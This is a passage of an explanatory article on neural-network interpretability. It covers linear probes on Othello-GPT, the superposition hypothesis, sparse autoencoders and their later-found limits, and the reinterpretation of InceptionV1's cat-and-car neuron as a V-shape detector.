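A nonlinear probe needs only two hidden neurons to solve the problem, since

s × t = ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − 1

When s and t are equal, one of the two ReLU terms is 2 and the other is 0, so the total is 1. When they differ, both terms are 0 and the total is −1. Nanda guessed that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe had learned something like this. If so, the network stored the features linearly and the probe added the nonlinear step, which would explain both sides of the earlier disagreement.

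On black's turns, t is always +1, so "black" is s and a linear probe can recover it. On white's turns, "black" is −s, so the same direction works with its sign reversed. As expected, the probes Nanda trained on the two halves of the data were nearly negatives of each other. A probe trained on black's turns also worked fairly well on white's turns once he swapped its answers, though it did worse in the corners.

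The algebra also explains why edits with a linear black-and-white probe had failed. To turn a disc black, an edit has to raise s on black's turns and lower it on white's, and adding one fixed vector can't do both.

### Testing the new labels

Nanda called his edits the weakest part of his investigation because he had tried them on only a few positions. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reported the systematic tests. Nanda and his coauthors trained one linear probe per layer on all moves, with the labels mine, theirs and empty, and scored it on 1,000 held-out games. The table shows the percentage of squares that each kind of probe got right at five of the eight points in the network, numbered 0 to 7.

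| Labels and probe | Point 0 | Point 2 | Point 4 | Point 6 | Point 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty (linear) | 62.2 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 | 74.4 |
| Black, white, empty (nonlinear) | – | 93.3 | 97.5 | 98.7 | 98.3 |
| Mine, theirs, empty (linear) | 90.9 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 99.5 |

With the new labels, the linear probe beat the nonlinear one at every point with figures for both. A linear probe on an untrained network reached at most 37% accuracy.

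The edits became simpler too. To change a disc from theirs to mine, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction v for that square to the residual stream x at each layer:

x′ = x + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. Over 1,000 cases, this edit averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the older step-by-step method and 2.72 without an edit. This result matters more than the accuracy figures because a probe can find information that the network never uses. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) also rebuilt the linear probes and reports near-perfect edits using their directions.

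Nanda and colleagues found separate evidence in the attention heads. Some attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's, as expected if the network computes the board in terms of "mine" and "theirs".

In the table, a linear probe for black and white gets as much as 75% right, partly because "empty" means the same under both sets of labels. A square is empty if nobody has played there, and Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy right after the first set of attention heads. The rest of the black-and-white probe's accuracy may come from information about who placed each disc. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the board from a summary of the moves that includes which player placed each disc but never works out which discs change colour. This reached 80% accuracy, while a linear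 black-and-white probe on Othello-GPT reached 74%. Giving a linear probe the network's activations along with the summary did not improve its accuracy.

With the labels mine, theirs and empty, the same summary reached 81% and a linear probe reached 99%, closing 92% of the gap between the summary and a perfect score. Garg's baseline could have been stronger, since a summary that roughly estimated the colour changes would score higher and leave less of the probe's accuracy to attribute to the network. Even so, the comparison shows that a linear probe can read the network's own tracking of captured discs with these labels but not with the other set.

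The network might also have stored a second copy of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a linear probe that reached 99.4% accuracy, deleting its directions from the activations, and training a new probe on what was left. The new probe reached 33%, no better than guessing among three labels. This rules out a second linear copy at that layer, but a linear probe could not have detected a nonlinear one.

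### Neurons that became readable

Neuron 1393 in layer 5 had needed two descriptions, one for each player's turns. With the new labels, one description covers both: C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine. These squares are adjacent on a diagonal, so playing on C0 would trap the disc on D1. The neuron detects one way C0 can be a legal move, and its output strongly raises the network's score for C0. Nanda got the same description by comparing the neuron's incoming weights with the probe's directions.

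The description is incomplete. When Nanda plotted the neuron's activations across many positions, almost all the positions with high activations had this pattern, but so did many with negative activations. The neuron also slightly raises the score for D1, which makes no sense if D1 is already occupied. Nanda thought the neuron might respond to a narrower version of the pattern and left the question open.

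Singh and colleagues automatically searched for descriptions of all the neurons. For each neuron they grew a decision tree, which predicts the activation from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions in a row. The questions could cover whether a square was mine, theirs or empty, which move a player had just made, and which discs had just changed colour. In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons had a tree with an R² above 0.7, meaning that the tree accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the neuron's activation.

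A claim that a neuron is uninterpretable depends on the vocabulary, maximum length and accuracy threshold set for descriptions, and this study specifies all three. The other 1,135 neurons in the layer fell short under these choices. Singh and colleagues point out that a tree limited to four questions could easily fail to describe a neuron that depends on five conditions at once, and that some features may be spread over groups of neurons. The standard way to grow a decision tree also picks one question at a time and can miss the best tree. So some of these neurons probably have a short description that the search didn't find, though nobody knows how many.

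To test the descriptions they found, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns for each square on the board, such as a diagonal and a row, either of which would make the square a legal move. They switched off the neurons whose trees matched the first pattern. If the trees are right, the network's predicted probability for the square should fall more when the first pattern makes it legal than when the second does. The probability fell by 0.057 on average in positions with the first pattern and by 0.031 in positions with the second.

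The difference was clearer for large effects outside the sixteen central squares, where the probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with the first pattern and 0.76% of positions with the second. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe. But the network still gave the move some probability without them in more than 90% of cases, so it must have other ways to recognise a legal move.

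### How the network works out the board

The format doesn't explain how the network computes the board from a list of moves. Othello-GPT can't update the board after each move for a whole game, as a person would, because each update would need at least one layer of its own, and the network has eight layers for up to 60 moves.

Nanda and colleagues unexpectedly found that the network also has directions for "flipped", meaning that the latest move changed a disc's colour. A linear probe for this property reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 97%. When the researchers subtracted the "flipped" direction for a disc that had just changed colour, the network largely predicted moves as though the disc had not changed, with 0.49 errors on average compared with 1.69 without the edit. The direction therefore affects the predictions, but its role in working out the rest of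 the board is unclear.

The relative labels make "flipped" more useful than it may seem. The player to move changes every turn, so a disc that keeps its colour switches between mine and theirs. A captured disc changes colour, so it is theirs both before and after the move. In terms of s, every untouched disc changes sign and every captured disc stays at −1.

In 2024, Jennifer Lin and coauthors argued that the network works out the board using many local rules of thumb rather than a compact method. Singh and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on that project, describe one such rule in a neuron in layer 1. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is right when the move has captured the discs on B4 and C4. But the neuron responds the same way whoever owned those discs, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers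 have to correct it. Lin and coauthors could not rule out that the network also has a more general method.

If they are right, many neurons in the early layers have a short description that applies to only one corner of the board. Each neuron would count as explained, but all the descriptions together would still not give a short account of the whole calculation.

The network also uses information other than its stored board to choose a move. Nanda and colleagues found positions where an early layer already had all the legal moves right, but the probe could not read the complete board until a later layer. These positions appeared from about the middle of the game and became more common towards the end. The researchers suggest that late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves, the network can use simpler cues. Editing the stored board still worked in those positions, with 0.11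 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit, so the network seems to use both.

The directions themselves may be part of a larger structure. A linear probe treats "mine on D1" and "mine on D2" as unrelated, and needs 192 separate directions for 64 squares and three labels. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label. It turns the network's activations into a matrix B and scores each combination as

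score(square, label) = rᵀBf

This probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. Edits based on it also brought the errors close to zero. Lee and colleagues recovered the separately trained linear directions from its parts and suggest that those directions are projections of a more structured representation. On this account, mine and theirs are still the right labels, but a list of directions leaves out what the squares have in common.

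Nearly all of these results are about the version trained on random games. The championship version was harder to read, and even Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe got at least 9.4% of squares wrong. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes work by Vafa and coauthors on a network trained on championship games. When two different openings led to the same board, the network could predict a move after one and reject the same move after the other. A network that relied only on the board would treat the two openings alike. Cao and colleagues infer that a network can predict legal moves, and its board can be read accurately, even if it has largely memorised patterns in its training games.

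The random-game version almost always ranks a legal move first, but Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% near the end.

### What the failed probe ruled out

Most of the methods were already available to Li and colleagues in 2022. Nanda and colleagues used the same network, the same kind of linear probe and the same test of edited boards, but changed the labels from black and white to mine and theirs. They describe the original choice as an example of "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white are natural labels for someone watching the game, but the network has to find legal moves for whichever player is next, and mine and theirs fit that task.

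They give the example of a hypothetical network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher looking for distance would call this representation nonlinear, but one looking for squared distance, the quantity Newton's law uses, would call it linear. Whether a representation counts as linear therefore depends on which quantity the researcher is looking for.

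A linear probe tests only whether a particular property has a direction in a particular set of activations. When it fails, the property may be absent, it may be present in a different format, or the network may store a related property that the researcher hasn't thought of. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe showed that the colours of the discs were not absent, but it could not distinguish between the other two explanations.

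One way to look for a missing label is to split the data. A linear probe for black fails on all moves together but succeeds on either player's turns alone, which suggests that the missing variable is whose turn it is. This method only works if someone thinks of the right way to divide the moves, and Nanda got the idea from a neuron that kept firing on every other move. Li and colleagues were right that linear probes could not find "black" in the network, but they had not tried probing for "mine", meaning the pieces of the player whose turn it is.

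## Neurons with unrelated triggers, explained by superposition

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. High-low frequency detectors and many Othello-GPT neurons each turned out to have a single short description, but Bricken and colleagues offered none for this neuron. They argued that the neuron is the wrong unit to explain and that the network's features are directions across many neurons.

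### Why mixed neurons looked like a dead end

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation of such neurons in machine learning to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and coauthors. In 2017, Chris Olah and coauthors showed a neuron that responds to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies, and wrote that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding networks.

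To read a network neuron by neuron, a researcher works out what each neuron responds to and then interprets the weights between neurons as steps in a calculation. A weight from a curve neuron to a circle neuron is easy to interpret. A weight from the neuron with four triggers might be there because of the citations, the dialogue, the HTTP requests or the Korean, and the neuron's activation doesn't show which of them is in the text. Listing all four triggers doesn't help much, because the list may be incomplete and the neurons it connects to may also have several triggers.

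Later parts of the network receive the same ambiguous number, so if they still treat Korean text and citations differently, they must distinguish them using other neurons that are active at the same time. The superposition hypothesis developed from this idea.

### The superposition hypothesis

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out the hypothesis and tested it in networks small enough to understand completely. According to the hypothesis, many neurons respond to several unrelated features because networks represent more features than they have neurons. A layer of n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, so the features' directions have to overlap. An active feature therefore slightly distorts readings along the directions that overlap with its own, an effect Elhage and colleagues call interference.

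Interference makes the network's predictions worse, so superposition helps only under three conditions. There must be more useful features than neurons. This is plausible for a language model, which may store facts about people mentioned less than once in a million words. The features must also be sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, so that two overlapping features are rarely active together. Finally, the network needs a nonlinearity, such as ReLU, that sets small errors to zero. Elhage and colleagues explain that in a purely linear network, the harm from interference always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature.

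A large layer can hold many more features than it has neurons, with only slight overlap between any two, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features: Korean text, an HTTP request and a citation. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. Treat neuron 1 as the horizontal axis and neuron 2 as the vertical axis, and place the features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees:

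Korean = (0.5, 0.87), HTTP = (−1, 0), citation = (0.5, −0.87)

These neurons have no ReLU of their own, so their activations can be negative. Neuron 1 has an activation of 0.5 on both Korean text and a citation. Someone who collected its top examples would find both and call the neuron a mixture.

The next layer reads a feature by multiplying the two activations by that feature's coordinates, adding the products and applying ReLU. For Korean text, the sum for the Korean direction is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87 = 1. The sums for the other two directions are both −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero.

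| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Korean reading | HTTP reading | Citation reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTTP | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Citation | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Korean and HTTP | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Korean and citation | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any single feature comes back exactly. Two features at once come back at half strength, and all three together cancel out.

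How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. Let p be the chance that each feature is active, independently of the others. Two active features give a squared error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and three give an error of 3, so the expected error is

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to give two features a neuron each and drop the third. The network's best output for the missing feature is then its average, p, which gives an expected error of p(1 − p). If each feature is active 1% of the time, the triangle has an error of about 0.00015 and dropping a feature has an error of 0.0099, about 65 times as much. The two errors are equal at p = 1/3, and dropping a feature is better when features are more common than that.

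### Superposition in trained toy networks

Elhage and colleagues found that training produces such arrangements without being designed to. They made artificial inputs from features that were each zero with a chosen probability and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. They then trained a network to compress the features into a smaller layer and reconstruct them.

Elhage and colleagues found that the way the network stored five features of different importance in two dimensions depended on how rare the features were. When all the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% absence, it stored all five as a pentagon.

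Polysemantic neurons appeared once the researchers added a ReLU to the small layer, which gives individual neurons a special role. With ten features and five neurons, common features each had their own neuron. As the features became rarer, more neurons represented several features, and some networks contained both kinds of neuron. In another experiment, a network with 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were sparse, it approximated the absolute values of more features than it had neurons, so superposition can support computation as well as storage.

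Many of the mixed neurons in that network had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. The top examples for such a neuron would nearly all show its main feature, and the others would appear only among weaker activations. Researchers had already seen the same pattern in language models, which is some evidence that the toy networks resemble real ones. But Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of what they found would apply to real networks.

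### Compound words in language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for superposition in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, which are linear probes that read at most k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 can detect a feature, a single neuron may be enough to represent it, but if detecting it takes several neurons, the feature may be spread across them.

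In one test, Gurnee and colleagues used 21 compound words such as "social security", whose parts mean something different on their own. Compound words suit superposition well because there are far too many for each to have its own neuron, and only one two-word phrase can end at any point in a text. For each of the 21, they found many neurons that separated it almost perfectly from phrases containing just one of its words. On a much wider range of text, the same neurons also fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

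Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model, for example, fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Its top examples do not show this. In a search of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 16 of the top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

The researchers then added the activations of three polysemantic neurons that all respond to "social security". Each neuron also fires for many other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but those phrases differ from neuron to neuron. The sum was higher for "social security" than for nearly every other combination of words they observed. They believed this was the first example of neuron superposition found in a real language model.

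Some neurons in the middle layers of these models appeared to respond to one broad context, such as French text or a particular programming language, rather than to several unrelated ones. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off a single French neuron in the smallest model, the model's prediction error on French text rose by 8% on average, while its error on other text hardly changed. They stressed that they could not rule out rare extra triggers, which random samples of text would probably miss.

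Sparse probing can give the same result with or without superposition. For example, a network could represent "athlete" with one neuron for footballers, another for tennis players and so on, each with a single clear meaning. A probe using several of these neurons would still do much better than a probe using only one. Sparse probing also requires researchers to choose a label in advance.

### Sparse autoencoders

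A sparse autoencoder searches for directions without labels. Bricken and colleagues define it as follows, where x is the list of neuron activations for one token:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The list f holds the activations of the latents, and there are usually more latents than neurons. Each column of W_d is one latent's direction, with a length of 1. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a fixed starting point, b_d, plus a sum of directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the average of

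‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second, ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the latents' activations, and λ sets the weight of that sum.

Without the second term, the autoencoder could simply copy each neuron into a latent and get a perfect reconstruction that explains nothing. The three-feature example shows how the penalty changes this. The neurons' activations for Korean text are 0.5 and 0.87. Copying them costs 0.5λ + 0.87λ = 1.37λ, while a single latent along the Korean direction costs λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the latent that matches the feature has the lower total. (The fixed length of the directions closes a loophole, since the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by making every direction longer and every activation smaller.)

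Recovering many sparse values from a few numbers is hard in general, and stronger methods exist than the simple encoder Bricken and colleagues used. They chose it partly because a stronger encoder might recover features that the network itself cannot use.

### Splitting 512 neurons into 4,096 latents

Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a model with one attention layer and one layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders of several sizes on 8 billion lists of activations and mainly studied one with 4,096 latents.

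One latent responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the data but 81% of the tokens that activate this latent, and 98% of those that activate it strongly. When the researchers forced the latent to a high value, the model wrote in Arabic script. Looking at neurons' top examples would not have revealed this latent, because only one neuron had any Arabic among its top 20, and it had just one example. The neuron most correlated with the latent responds to a mixture of languages other than English. This fits the superposition hypothesis, under which features that rarely occur together can share a neuron with little interference, since a passage is rarely in two languages at once.

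To compare latents with neurons more generally, one of the authors rated a random sample of 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The rater looked at 412 ranges of activation, from weak to strong, instead of only the top examples. The maximum score of 14 required a confident and specific hypothesis that fitted both the inputs and the effect on the model's output. The median score for an activation range was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means that the rater could not form a hypothesis for a typical neuron.

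The difference is very large, but the sample is small and the single rater was an author. An automated test supports the comparison. A language model wrote a description of each unit and used it to judge which tokens the unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The autoencoder is not trained on these output effects, so they provide a separate check.

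Latents can also look meaningless at first. Three of the 4,096 respond to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. One fires mainly on the letters and another on the digits, but the third seemed to follow no clear rule. Bricken and colleagues noticed that it responded to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. They then decoded its other top examples and found readable text, which the other two latents' top examples did not contain. The third latent responds to base64 that encodes readable text, a rule that a person could hardly have guessed from the undecoded strings.

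The latents do not capture everything the layer does. When the researchers replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement that the layer makes to its predictions. They warned that this percentage may be misleading, because explaining the remainder could take a very large number of rare features.

### Splitting neurons in InceptionV1

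Gorton's autoencoders also split some of InceptionV1's mixed neurons. When Olah and coauthors catalogued the network's early neurons in 2020, they could not categorise neuron 44 in layer conv2d1. Gorton found that it contributes to latents for brightness changes at various angles, colour contrasts and more complex striped patterns.

Another neuron, number 359 in mixed3b, responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it mainly into three latents, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. As λ rose, the double-curve latent became weaker and the single-curve latents became stronger.

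This fits the idea that the neuron combines two separate curve features. It also shows that an autoencoder can split the same neuron in different ways, depending on a number the researcher chooses. Gorton calls the work a very early report and offers these neurons as examples, so it does not estimate how many polysemantic neurons an autoencoder would split cleanly.

### What later work found about the limits

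These results made sparse autoencoders one of the main tools of interpretability, and researchers soon applied them to much larger models. Work from 2025 and 2026 has cast doubt on whether the latents are the network's own features.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders recover the true features, using artificial activations whose features they knew. The features were 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and each activation was the sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of which were the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.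 A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted ones on real language models, where nobody knows the true features. Some restricted versions had directions or encoder weights fixed at random values, and others had to keep their directions close to random starting points. On an automated test of how well descriptions fit the latents, the restricted versions scored 0.87 and the ordinary ones 0.90. On a test of targeted edits to the model's knowledge, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

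However, directions kept "close to random" could still move substantially. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions, and a direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting direction. The comparison therefore shows that common tests can't distinguish a well-trained autoencoder from one that could hardly learn its directions, but it doesn't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

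The latents also depend on choices unrelated to the network under study. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Paulo and Belrose that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different latents. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 latent in an autoencoder with 512 latents, three in one with 4,096 and many more in one with 16,384. A single latent can also mix several features. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that this happens when features often occur together, because training rewards both accurate reconstruction and few active latents.

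Some of these problems may come from treating every concept as a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that some concepts lie along curved surfaces, which an autoencoder can cover with many different sets of short, straight pieces. Two training runs could then produce different but equally valid latents, and a single latent might make no sense without its neighbours. This would explain the instability, but it would also mean that latents, like neurons, are not always the right unit to interpret.

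Autoencoders are most useful when no labelled examples are available. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that in SAEBench, a standard set of tests, simple probes on the original activations often matched or beat autoencoder latents when there were labelled examples. The clearest advantage of autoencoders is that they can find features nobody thought to look for, such as the latent for readable text encoded in base64.

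### A different unit, and the same mixed neuron

Superposition explains why a polysemantic neuron is a mixture, but the short descriptions apply to directions rather than to the neuron. This differs from earlier cases such as the Othello-GPT neuron, which had seemed to need two descriptions until Nanda found one. Under superposition, the neuron with four triggers has no such single description. In the three-feature example, the most accurate statement about neuron 1 is still "half the Korean feature, plus half the citation feature, minus the HTTP feature".

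In a real network, a statement like that is much longer. The direction of the Arabic latent has a weight of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons. In a comment published with the paper by Bricken and colleagues, Nanda reported training an autoencoder on a similar model and finding that 92% of the autoencoder's latents were spread over more than ten neurons. A typical neuron therefore contributes to many latents. If the superposition account is right, such a neuron cannot be explained within any reasonable limit on length, even by somebody who knows every feature in the layer. Superposition would then be a reason to stop looking for a hypothesis that explains the neuron, so it matters whether the account is right for a particular neuron.

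### Other reasons for mixed neurons

Superposition is one explanation for the polysemanticity observed in neurons. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. But neurons can be polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature, as in the earlier example of grass and wheels, which had two features and two neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that even features at right angles to one another produce polysemantic neurons if their directions don't line up with the neurons.

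Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident during training. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a 2024 result by Lecomte and coauthors, who found that noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activations can produce them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this can happen even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

Bricken and colleagues found another cause of polysemanticity when they tried to build language models without superposition. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. A small calculation explains why. Suppose four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common and never occur together, and each is always followed by its own word. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off.

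If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the next word perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three words. Its average error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right word, is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and its error is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore produces a mixed neuron. In this case, the activations contain no distinct directions for A and B, so no sparse autoencoder could separate them.

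Some neurons may look polysemantic only because observers sort their inputs by meaning. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) examines neurons that fire for "bank" as both a lender and a riverside. The two meanings are unrelated, but the neuron may simply respond to the word. In nine language models, sentences that shared a word with different meanings activated more of the same neurons than sentences that shared a meaning but used different words. A standard measure of polysemanticity considered only meanings, and correcting for shared words in GPT-2 removed about 10% of the neurons it had flagged. The correction covered only the clearest cases, so the true share may be higher.

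Sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, so a successful one doesn't show which explanation is right. Stronger evidence would be a set of directions that outnumber the neurons, can each be read separately, and affect the output as expected from their descriptions. The "social security" neurons and the Arabic latent meet part of this standard, but they don't show how many other neurons are polysemantic for the same reason. Even the textbook example, an InceptionV1 neuron that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars, is now disputed, since a 2026 reading gives it a single description.

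## The cat-and-car neuron, reread as a V-shape detector

Neuron 4e:55 is number 55 in mixed4e, one of the later layers of InceptionV1. It fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so for years researchers used it as the standard example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things. In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped make it famous, proposed that cats and cars activate it because both contain a V shape.

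### Cat faces, car fronts and cat legs

In 2020, Olah and colleagues reported that the neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Each trigger was easy to name, so they never called the neuron uninterpretable, but they wrote that it "isn't responding to some commonality of cars and cat faces". Their evidence was that images optimised to activate the neuron showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts.

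Olah and colleagues called a neuron polysemantic only if its triggers were unrelated. They used "multifaceted" for neurons that respond to different versions of the same thing, such as those in InceptionV1 that fire for dog heads facing either left or right, which the network detects along separate paths and then combines. The choice of term depends on whether the observer can see a connection between the triggers, and they saw none for 4e:55.

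Olah and colleagues refer readers to *Feature Visualization* (2017), which Olah wrote with other coauthors, for more on this neuron. Its appendix notes that many neurons in mixed4e respond to several concepts, but that these concepts usually look alike. Nobody seems to have applied this observation to neuron 55.

### The textbook example of superposition

Olah and colleagues also proposed a cause for polysemantic neurons. A neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars by combining windows at the top of its view with wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no equally pure car neuron, and the car neuron's output goes to several neurons that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, because the network can still recover the dog feature later as long as dogs and cars don't appear together.

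This circuit doesn't include 4e:55, and the essay contains no similar analysis of that neuron's weights. Writers still came to use the neuron to explain superposition. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* presented it to general readers as the kind of puzzle that led researchers to the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues.

AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?* also used the cat-and-car neuron as its main example and ruled out a shared feature "as far as anyone can tell". Another version of the article bases this on an experiment in which researchers optimised several images at once, with a reward for making them differ, and got a cat face, a car and furry legs. It argues that if the neuron responded to something cats and cars share, the procedure would have produced a strange picture of that shared thing.

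### A V in both pictures

Cammarata changed his mind after looking at the old images again. thezvi quotes him describing how he opened a grid he had seen hundreds of times and, for the first time, spent a few seconds wondering what one thing it might show. Almost at once, the answer seemed obvious to him: a V shape. A cat's face tapers from the ears to the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a similar point. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that this took about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the network.

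So Cammarata, at least, had not seriously searched for a shared feature before the flat denial of 2020. A commenter on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had suggested that a neuron might represent a concept the observer doesn't know, as when someone who has never studied thermodynamics looks at a direction that tracks entropy. But the observers of this neuron already knew what a V was; they were naming objects rather than shapes.

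A shared shape is more than a neat summary only if it covers inputs that the old list leaves out. IBTimes UK reports that the neuron also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, and Head Topics adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. According to the Hindustan Times, it does not fire for a snail's shell or the face of a dobermann. IBTimes UK and Head Topics both report that rounded shapes push the activation down. (Because InceptionV1 applies ReLU, a push below zero is visible only in the sum before that step.)

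The pool table and the flames are better evidence for the V-shape reading than the fox and the bullet train. A fox resembles a cat, and a bullet train, like a car, is a vehicle with a shiny front, so someone who thought the neuron detected cats and cars could easily accept both. The pool table and the flames are harder to explain that way because they have no fur, whiskers, headlights or windscreen. But if a pool table produces only a tenth of the activation that a cat does, the V is a small part of what the neuron responds to.

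Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. The phrase "V-shape neuron" suggests a stronger claim, that the neuron responds to a V whatever the object is. In the revised version, the V explains why the same neuron detects both cats and cars, but the neuron's response may still depend on the object being a cat or a car.

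Cammarata treats 4e:55 as one of a family of similar neurons. In another passage that thezvi quotes, he writes that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred pose neurons, each responding to one pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects, and that to his knowledge nobody had noticed them. They are a small part of a network with several thousand neurons, but researchers can test a family in ways they can't test a single neuron, such as with the rotation test they ran on the curve detectors.

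Pose neurons would also make the car circuit less mysterious. If some of the supposed dog neurons respond to any object facing a certain way, they should receive positive weights from a car neuron.

### Why the varied images did not rule out a V

The optimised images were the main evidence against a shared feature, and the way researchers made them differ weakens that evidence. *Feature Visualization* describes the reward. For each image a, the procedure takes one layer of the network and fills in a table

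G_a(i, j) = Σₚ hᵢ(p) · hⱼ(p)

where hᵢ(p) is the activation of neuron i at position p. The reward for variety is then

D = −Σ (G_a · G_b) / (‖G_a‖ ‖G_b‖)

summed over all pairs of different images. It is highest when the images' tables have as little as possible in common.

The table sums over every position, so it records which neurons fire together but not where in the image. Two images with the same layout can therefore get a high reward if their textures and parts differ. Suppose a neuron responds to a V made of any material. The reward favours changing the material, but the V has to stay because the neuron would activate less without it. The procedure could easily produce a V of fur and a V of painted metal, which people would recognise as a cat and a car.

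The explainer's argument therefore wrongly assumes that a shared feature must appear in a strange picture of its own. The way to look for one is to ask what all the varied images have in common, as Schubert and colleagues did with their images of the high-low frequency detectors.

But the same images also count against the strong version of the V reading. The procedure adds only what raises the activation, so it would not have added eyes and whiskers if a bare V were enough. One possible reply is that a neuron this deep in the network receives its input from neurons that already respond to snouts and headlights, so a V may activate it strongly only when made of those parts. In that case the objects still matter, as the revised version allows.

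### Tests that would separate a V from a list

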